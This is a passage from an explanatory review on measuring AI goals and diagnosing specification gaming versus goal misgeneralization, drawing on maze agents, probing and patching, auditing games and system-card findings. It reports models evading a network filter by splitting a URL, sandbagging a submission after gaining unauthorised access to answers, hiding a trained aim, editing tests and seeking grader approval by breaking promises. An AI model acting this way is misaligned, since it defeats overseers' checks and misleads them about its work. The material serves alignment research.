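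The map may still explain some of the mistakes. In the largest grids, 130 of the model's 787 correct moves (17%) were wrong according to the map. Suppose that the map is wrong equally often where the model errs, that the real grid has one best move, and that the model picks among the three wrong moves at random. If the map also has one best move, it would match the model's wrong move about 6% of the time (17% × 1/3). If the map has two best moves, the figure is about 39%. The observed 60% is higher than both.

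But the model's mistakes are probably not random. A model that rarely turns back or walks into walls may have only one plausible wrong move, and a map with two best moves would then often match it by luck. In that case, chance alone could produce more than 60%. The results for different wall densities fit this explanation. The match was 88.4% in fairly open grids, where several moves are often equally good, and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. (The published rates are also hard to reconcile for those mazes. The others imply an inverse rate of about 39%, but the study reports 60.9%.)

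The researchers also tried allowing up to ten candidate positions each for the agent and the goal, and the decoded maps then fit the model's moves better than the real grid did. This is weaker support than it looks, because allowing more candidates usually means more moves count as correct.

A better baseline would replace each wrong move with another wrong move the model might plausibly have made, and count how often the replacement fits the decoded map. Comparing squares where the model usually errs with squares where it rarely does would also help. The prompt describes only the current grid, so the activations before reasoning should be the same whenever the model is on the same square of the same grid. If it moves correctly from there in one run and wrongly in another, the decoded map can't explain the difference.

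### When researchers can read information but not use it

The same study tested whether the decoded information affects the model's moves. The researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had different best moves. They kept only the pairs where the model moved correctly in both grids, then patched activations from one grid into the other. In 456 attempts, patching any one of three layers never changed the move. These attempts included the layer and text positions from which the probe had read its map.

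Patching all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid description or at the token just before the answer. Neither result reveals much, because replacing every layer's activations throughout the grid description is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer includes the last layer, from which the model computes the answer.

The failures have at least two explanations. The map that the probe decodes may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the model may use it but have other copies of the same information. The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-OSS-20B carries a rough map, but not that the decoded copy guides its moves. The decoded goal location doesn't yet qualify as a goal representation. In the maze network, by contrast, editing a single activation often redirected the mouse.

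Researchers could next patch blocks of neighbouring layers, making the blocks smaller until the effect disappears. The end of the model's reasoning is a promising place to try this. Accuracy in decoding the model's map of the grid fell from 75% to 60% there, but a separate probe could predict the next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning. The model may have replaced the map with a decision about where to go.

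The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because an agent walking down a corridor repeats the same move.

### When good behaviour may hide another aim

Researchers can test whether auditors can find a concealed goal by building one into a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models (graders that imitate human judgements) and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public.

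Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring needless decimal places and film recommendations. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, leaving out five. The model began to exploit those five more often as well, so it had apparently learned something broader than the specific behaviours it was trained to produce.

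At this stage, the model would often admit what it was doing. A final round of training taught it to conceal its aim, and in 100 automated interrogations it almost never admitted it, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Two indirect methods also stopped working. Marks and colleagues had obtained relevant information from 1.2% of samples by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and from 11.4% by having it complete a third-person description of itself.

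Sheshadri and colleagues still found a clue in the model's activations, which they broke down into features using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn, one was active wherever the model exploited a bias. It responded to unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote, as well as to the invented documents about biases.

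The researchers found the feature more easily because they already knew the secret, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and technology, so an auditor might have passed over it. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model exploits every bias less, including the five left out of training.

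The model's behaviour was somewhat suspicious, since it kept adding decimal places and recommending films. The main conflict was between its behaviour and its statements about itself, and its denials should carry very little weight here.

Evidence about commercial models is harder to interpret because nobody knows their goals in advance. Beginning with its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic has looked for signs that its models think about graders without writing about them. Its main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short text descriptions.

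Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes a test on tens of thousands of training runs. Researchers translated the model's activations into text at 50 random points in each run, and a Claude model judged whether these descriptions referred to a grader. In about 5% of runs they did so even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned a grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and suspects the true figure could be higher because the test examined so few points in each run.

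The true figure could also be lower. With 50 descriptions per run, a false alarm rate of one description in 1,000 would by itself flag about 5% of runs. Anthropic has some confidence from other experiments that the descriptions are not just made up, but the 5% figure means little without a known false alarm rate.

Comparing environments helps with this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, divided coding environments by how likely a model was to exploit the grader. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and descriptions of exploiting the grader occurred almost only in those environments. Simpler probes, built by comparing activations on sentences that did and did not mention grading, supported this pattern. Grader awareness also increased during training. A constant rate of false alarms would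 not explain these results, although the environments may differ in other ways that affect the tool.

Sparse autoencoders had worked on the modified Llama, but the researchers failed to measure grader awareness with them. Failing to find a goal with one tool is therefore weak evidence that the goal is absent.

Most of the descriptions only noted that a grader existed. A model in training can correctly believe this without making the grader's approval its goal. To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it with steering. This mostly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. Citing the same work, Højmark and colleagues add that the steering lowered the model's reward in training.

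Grader awareness therefore seems to cause some of the behaviour that training rewards. Anthropic also found that grader awareness was weaker in real use than in the relevant training environments, so some of that behaviour may not carry over to real use. But these results don't establish that the model would satisfy the grader rather than the user if it couldn't satisfy both, and they come from a different version of the model than the one released. Implanting opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would test this more directly.

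Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports no new concerning alignment properties. That is reassuring, but such a general finding doesn't show whether the model's good behaviour depends on what it expects a grader to reward.

### When written reasoning and action differ

Models often write out their reasoning before acting, and this reasoning can make the action sound more innocent than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 was not allowed to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the web address into pieces so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The command alone is good evidence that the model was evading the filter. Descriptions of the model's activations, which mentioned a trick to bypass the filter, add some support.

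An agent's reasoning sometimes reveals more than its actions. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A researcher who saw only the submission might have thought it was an honest attempt.

A model may also notice a problem while reasoning and then ignore it. Anthropic suppressed activations linked to awareness of being tested while running Claude Opus 4.8 in 200 scenarios. In the scenarios where misbehaviour increased most, the model often raised a relevant concern in its reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. The awareness may have been making the model more honest. But this steering also damaged the quality of the model's output, and steering with unrelated vectors, such as one for the difference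 between a train arriving and leaving, increased misbehaviour too, though by less. Some of the gap between reasoning and answer could therefore be a side effect of steering.

In other cases, the missing explanation may be a mistake. Claude Mythos 5 was asked to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it stopped after one search. A counter showed that it had 2.43 million tokens left, yet the descriptions of its activations mentioned running out. The model may have stopped because it falsely believed it was short of tokens, rather than because it was indifferent to the task. Researchers could test this by reminding the model of its remaining budget just before it decides whether to stop.

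Reasoning that reveals a bad motive is usually much better evidence than reasoning that doesn't, because a model can act on a motive without writing it down. Not finding such a statement is even weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from making one. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model not to admit its aim, the admissions nearly vanished while the exploitation continued at the same rate. They trained the model's answers, but penalising what a model writes in its reasoning could have a similar effect. Training on probe scores could likewise teach a model activations that the probes miss. Anthropic says it never used probe scores as a direct training signal, which reduced this pressure on its models.

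When a model's written reasoning conflicts with its actions, researchers can change the supposed motive while keeping the task the same, as in the tests that changed o3's beliefs about its grader. If the model's actions change accordingly, the belief influences them, whatever the model wrote.

### Can a goal be measured objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a measurement describes how well a researcher's model fits an agent, not a goal the agent has independently of that model.

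Part of their argument is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or just an end to its hunger. Every detail added to the description creates another possible goal, and the list has no natural end. Some measures also give strange results. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering fits that goal as well as a careful search does. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

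They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave the networks' weights to a probe. The probe did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned.

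The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. The probe had to use only the raw weights of many separately trained networks to find a code for each task that the networks shared. Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes their weights look quite different. Most of the studies above instead examined the activations of one network at a time. Mini and colleagues could remove the mouse's interest in cheese in nearly all of their maze networks, but they computed a new steering vector for each network.

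The best reply to the broader argument is to accept that the answer depends on the candidate goals and the environments, and to state both. "This mouse goes to the corner more often than to the cheese in mazes of this kind" is a testable claim. Højmark and colleagues take this approach when they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. The candidate goals need only be as detailed as the decision requires. A designer who wants the mouse to fetch cheese has to separate cheese from the corner, but may not care which type of cheese the mouse prefers.

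Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is about whether one true goal lies behind all the measurements. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't identify a goal without an assumption about how the agent plans, which gives some support to the sceptics. But predicting whether the mouse will miss the cheese doesn't require settling whether it has one true goal.

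Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents interact in realistic simulations, without first defining the agents' goals. This could reveal behaviour that no one thought to test for. But someone must choose what to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people may use AI agents quite differently in future.

### What each pattern of evidence supports

These conclusions apply only to the environments or inputs that the researchers tested.

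| Evidence | Warranted conclusion | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, probes and edits all point to one goal | The agent probably pursues that goal, or something close to it | Try environments that separate it from similar goals |
| The value estimate favours one target and the policy pursues another | The policy is the better guide to what the agent will do | Build environments where the two targets call for opposite moves |
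| Wrong moves are right on a decoded map | A false belief may explain them, if the match beats chance | Compare them with other plausible wrong moves |
| A probe can read the information, but editing it does nothing | The agent carries the information, but may not use that copy | Patch several layers together, then narrow them down |
| The model denies an aim that its actions and activations suggest | The denial is weak evidence | Suppress the suspicious feature and look for a change in behaviour |
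| Activations refer to a grader, but behaviour looks good | The model may be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval | Change what the model believes the grader rewards |
| Written reasoning is innocent, but the action is not | The action counts for more, though it could be a mistake | Correct the possible mistake and see whether the action changes |
| Written reasoning reveals a bad motive, but the action looks good | The motive deserves serious attention | Change the circumstances so that the motive calls for a different action |

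## Deciding between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Designers who know that a mouse pursues the corner still don't know what went wrong. They may have written a reward for reaching the corner, or they may have written a correct reward but trained the mouse only in mazes where the cheese was in the corner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still distinguishes these cases, as goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. The distinction matters in practice because designers need to rewrite the reward in the first case and change the training mazes in the second.

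### The same behaviour under different rewards

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, trained a simple agent on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite one. Two pits end the episode, normally with a reward of −10. Any other step gives −0.1, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. When Jueng changed the pit reward to 5, the agent learned to go to a pit in all ten training runs. It also did so in all ten runs with a pit reward of 20.

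The nearest pit is four steps away and the goal is eight. If a pit pays R, going there is worth

0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

Going to the goal is worth 6.38, so a pit is the better choice only if R is above about 7.77. When R is 20, a pit is worth 16.86, so the agent is doing what the reward favours, which is specification gaming. When R is 5, a pit is worth only 4.00, so the agent is choosing badly even by the reward as written. The pit is closer and ends the run, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth.

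The second result is a failure to explore, which Jueng at first mistook for reward hacking. It isn't goal misgeneralization either, because the agent was still in its training environment, where the reward favoured the goal. Restoring the penalty for pits would probably fix both agents' behaviour, so the fact that changing the reward fixes a bad behaviour doesn't prove that the old reward favoured it.

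The label also depends on how the reward function scores situations that training didn't include. Suppose two designers each train a mouse to navigate mazes. One gives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, the other gives 10 for reaching the corner, and either event ends the run. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, the two rewards are always equal during training, so the same random seed produces identical networks. When the cheese is later moved, both mice run to the corner. The first designer's reward function gives 0 for this and the second's gives 10, so under the usual definitions the first case is goal misgeneralization and the second is specification gaming.

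This is awkward because the flaw in the second reward had no effect on the mouse. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying failures by their cause instead. If no training happens in the test, the reward the behaviour would receive there can't have caused it. The causes are the rewards the agent received in training and the way it generalized from them. On this view, both mice generalized badly. The second designer still has a faulty reward, but correcting it without changing the mazes would produce the same mouse.

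### The decision steps

These examples suggest the following procedure:

1. Establish what the agent pursued and whether it acted competently. If it got lost, the failure is one of capability.
2. Take a situation where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. Use the training reward to score both what the agent did and what the designers wanted it to do. If the agent's behaviour scores at least as well, the specification is at fault.
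3. If the intended behaviour scores higher, check how often training included such conflicts. If it rarely or never did, the goal misgeneralized. If conflicts were common, suspect that the agent explored too little or that training stopped too early.
4. If the reward is undefined in that situation, find out what the designers meant it to pay.
5. If the specification is at fault but training contained no conflicts, correct the reward and add conflicts. Neither change is enough alone.

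Step 4 comes up often when the new situation is very different from training. *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that there may then be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, which blurs the distinction. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that writes changes to software. During training, people compare its proposals and merge the good ones. The system learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, and eventually steals money to bribe people to click it.

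Shah and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization. That is right if the reward meant "a programmer judges this change useful", because a programmer who is bribed to click merge hasn't made that judgement. If the reward meant "someone clicks merge", a bribed click earns it, so the specification is at fault. Nobody needed to choose between the two meanings while programmers were honest, because both gave the same rewards.

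Sometimes the designers' intention is clear but nobody knows which behaviour training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it saw few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues therefore don't decide whether this was specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, which only an examination of the ratings could establish.

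### Four cases

| Case | What the reward pays when the goals conflict | Conflicts in training | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner maze | Reaching the cheese | None in the strictest version | Goal misgeneralization |
| Line and gem | Undefined | None | Depends on what the designers meant |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, preferably soon | Hardly any | Goal misgeneralization, usually mild |
| Reward-seeking language model | Whatever the grader approves of | Likely if the grader is flawed | Possibly both |

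The corner maze is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it is, but it runs past the cheese. Counting the choice of training mazes as part of the specification, because the designers could have moved the cheese, would make almost every case of goal misgeneralization a specification failure. We could then no longer tell from the label whether to change the reward or the mazes.

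The agent was rewarded in training for collecting a yellow line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues count its preference for the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines. If they meant it to collect yellow things, it chose correctly, and if they had no intention either way, there was no failure to classify. Designers should write down their intention before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the agent did what they wanted all along.

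An agent that relies on the green colour channel, as some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to, may choose a green line over a yellow gem. This would be goal misgeneralization even if the designer wanted the agent to pursue yellow objects.

In the game with keys and chests, the mouse gets reward only for opening chests. If it collects keys it doesn't need before opening its last chest, it gets slightly less reward than if it had gone straight there, but there were too few keys in training for the difference to matter. This points to goal misgeneralization. The cause could instead be a capability failure, because keys are useful and the mouse may be bad at working out how many it needs. That explanation is plausible for a short detour, but less so when the mouse leaves a chest unopened and spends the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Even then, it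 may have mistaken the display for keys in the maze.

Treating this failure as a flaw in the reward wouldn't help. The designers could have added a penalty for each key the mouse collected beyond the number of chests, but training never included more keys than chests, so the mouse would never have incurred it.

### When the proxy is the grader's approval

The reward-seeking language model is harder to classify. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied usually broke a promise in order to finish a task if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but usually kept the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

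The argument for specification gaming is that a grader that checks only whether code works is flawed, because it gives full reward to a model that breaks promises to get working code. Højmark and colleagues note that when a grader's judgement differs from what the developers want, training pushes directly against the intended behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from another experiment, in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

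The argument for goal misgeneralization is that the checkpoint seems to have learned more than a habit of breaking promises. Its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, which suggests that it was pursuing the grader's approval. A model could learn this goal from a faultless grader too, because seeking approval and doing what users want would then earn the same reward. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only later, when there was no grader or a poor one.

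Both labels can be correct because they apply to different parts of the failure. A flawed grader can reward seeking approval more than serving the user, and the model can then carry that goal into tasks unlike any in training. A repaired grader would no longer reward broken promises, but the model might keep the goal. To decide how much of o3's behaviour to attribute to the specification, one would have to check how its training graders scored answers that the developers would have rejected.

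The decision steps cannot reveal the learned goal when the proxy is whatever the grader rewards. Whenever the grader's rewards differ from what the developers intended, step 2 classifies the behaviour as specification gaming because the proxy is rewarded. To identify the goal, researchers need situations without a grader, or ones in which the model is wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when asked for an odd number because it was following stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. If the real grader would have rewarded an odd number, the answer was a case of goal misgeneralization.

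A model can also tamper with the grader, as Redwood Research's models did when they edited the tests meant to check their code. The edited tests give a high score and the originals would give a low one, so the answer to step 2 depends on which tests count as the reward. *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts tampering in a separate category for this reason.

### Retraining with the same reward

Designers can test a diagnosis of goal misgeneralization by keeping the reward, adding distinguishing environments to training, and seeing whether the proxy disappears.

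| Result after adding conflicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues the intended goal and earns high reward | The reward was adequate and training had lacked conflicts, so the goal had misgeneralized |
| The agent pursues the proxy and earns high reward | The reward pays for the proxy, so the specification is at fault |
| The agent pursues the proxy and earns low reward | There were too few conflicts, or training was too short or explored too little |

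Shah and colleagues got the first result with the agent that hoarded shields after the monsters were gone. They kept the reward the same but lengthened the training runs from 25 steps to 100, so that the agent experienced periods without monsters. The new agent behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this much more systematically, although they were looking for a way to prevent goal misgeneralization rather than to diagnose it. They used three games, in which the proxies were the corner, a dish that usually held the cheese, and keys. The share of distinguishing mazes in the training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They trained networks for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the game with keys, and tested them on 256 distinguishing mazes. They compared three training methods:

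- Domain randomization, the standard method, draws every maze from the fixed mix.
- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) estimates the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) in newly drawn mazes, stores up to 4,096 of those with the highest regret, and trains on the stored mazes.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored mazes, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

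A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Methods that look for high-regret mazes therefore collect the rare ones that expose the proxy, even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If a policy's worst regret over all mixes of mazes is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average true return is at most ε below the best possible in any mix, even one made up entirely of distinguishing mazes. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters about its situation, because there may then be no single policy that is best everywhere.

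In the corner game, standard training needed about 10% of mazes to be distinguishing ones to overcome the proxy, while all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese with only 1%. ACCEL did best when a program calculated the best possible return in each maze exactly, which made its regret estimates more reliable. With these estimates, it prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero. At the lowest of these shares, standard training would spend only about 2,000 of its 200 million steps in distinguishing mazes, if runs in all mazes were equally long.

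Proxy return was low where true return was high, and the mice still did well in ordinary mazes, except those trained only on mazes with few chests that then faced many. The added conflicts had therefore changed what the mice pursued rather than just making them better at mazes.

A proxy that survives retraining is weaker evidence. In the corner game, at a share of 1%, the mouse kept running to the corner under standard training, and a designer might have wrongly blamed the reward. Longer training helps only somewhat. In the dish game, standard training took more than 200 million steps to overcome the proxy at a share of 1 in 1,000. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

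The regret-based methods can fail too. They can't select distinguishing mazes that never occur, although a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese by itself succeeded even when the original mix contained none. In the game with keys, ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the mouse's past scores. A mouse rarely does very well by luck when there are few chests, so these estimates probably made its regret look too small. Choosing mazes by low return instead of high regret was worse still. In the corner game, about 80% of the stored mazes usually had unreachable cheese.

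Designers can therefore diagnose the failure best by making conflicts common, perhaps in half of all training mazes, and checking the reward the agent earns in them. If a new network trained on these mazes pursues cheese, the reward can teach the intended goal, but only continued training of the original network can show whether it will unlearn going to the corner.

All these results assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the reward were for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse would have no regret under that reward when the cheese was elsewhere. The regret-based methods would then have no basis for selecting those mazes, and any training there would strengthen the proxy.

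*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests also measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few of them is enough, the rewards clearly caused the failure. If even large corrections hardly help, the agent has a strong inductive bias towards the wrong goal. Designers could run both experiments, adding conflicts in one and correcting rewards in the other.

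### Why a reward-seeker can pass

Retraining exposes the mouse that seeks the corner because the corner stays where it is when the cheese moves. A language model that seeks its grader's approval has no such fixed target. If developers add tasks that can be finished only by breaking a promise, and a correct grader rewards keeping it, the model can learn what this grader rewards and keep its promises while still seeking approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly gets high reward, so training does not penalise it.

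The result would look like the first row of the table above, with the intended behaviour and high reward, but the model may have changed only its beliefs about what graders reward in such tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this from earlier work, in which training a model to behave well generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Training corrects a reward-seeker's mistaken beliefs about the grader, but this makes it better at seeking reward. Developers could test whether the proxy remains by implanting opposite beliefs about the grader, both before and after retraining. If the retrained model still switches between honesty and dishonesty when its beliefs change, the added tasks haven't removed the goal. If the switching stops, that is better evidence that the goal is gone than good scores on the added tasks.

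### Agents with more than one goal

So far we have mostly asked which single goal an agent pursues. Turner objects to the common view that training first selects the goals that earn the most reward, and that inductive bias then breaks the tie between them.

Turner's example is the mouse that trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Merely going to that region would often have missed the cheese, so it would have earned less reward than seeking the cheese. Turner argues that if reward always took priority, training would have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. The mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead, so Turner concludes that some of its goals wouldn't maximise reward on their own.

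Another researcher doubted that anyone holds the view Turner attacks, since it would imply that training usually produces memorisation of the training data. The mouse example is also less decisive than it looks. Most of the mouse's failures came when the cheese was outside the 5 × 5 region, where it never appeared during training. A mouse that sought cheese inside the region and otherwise went to the corner could have earned full reward in training.

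Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments support Turner's point better. In the corner game, mice kept pursuing the corner even when 1% of their training mazes rewarded them for doing otherwise. The proxy therefore earned less reward in training than the intended goal, but the difference was presumably too small to overcome the network's bias towards the proxy.

If Turner is right, a label should apply to an agent's behaviour in a kind of situation rather than to the whole agent. The mouse's designers wanted it to pursue cheese, and its pursuit of the corner did little harm in training, but the balance between the two goals generalized badly. A language model might similarly try to serve users in conversation and graders in programming tasks, and a flawed reward might explain only some of its behaviour. Giving such a model a single label could lead developers to repair the grader but overlook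 the tasks missing from training, or to add those tasks but leave the grader flawed.

### What internal evidence adds

Looking inside the network helps most with step 1. If a mouse runs past the cheese and its activations show no trace of where the cheese is, it may be unable to recognise cheese in new places. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure unless a little tuning fixed it. If the activations track the cheese and editing them redirects the mouse, it is less likely that the mouse ran past because it couldn't see the cheese. Internal evidence can also suggest a proxy that nobody listed, such as a grader that is never mentioned in the model's output.

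Anthropic found that suppressing a model's awareness of graders reduced some of the habits that graders reward. Developers could run a similar test on a retrained model that has passed the added tasks, to see whether its good behaviour still depends on awareness of a grader.

But no probe or edit can establish what reward the agent would have received, whether training included conflicts, or what the designers meant. The two mice have identical networks, although one was rewarded for reaching the cheese and the other for reaching the corner, so every internal test gives the same result for both. A researcher has to read the reward code to find out which designer wrote the correct reward.

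Most rewards depend only on an agent's behaviour, but *Outer vs inner misalignment* mentions speculative proposals to reward or penalise its activations too. Under such a reward, failing to penalise the right activations would be a flaw in the specification, so some cases now labelled goal misgeneralization would become specification gaming. Shah and colleagues see promise in selecting models that give good answers for good reasons, but warn that this could produce a model that deceives the interpretability tools as well.
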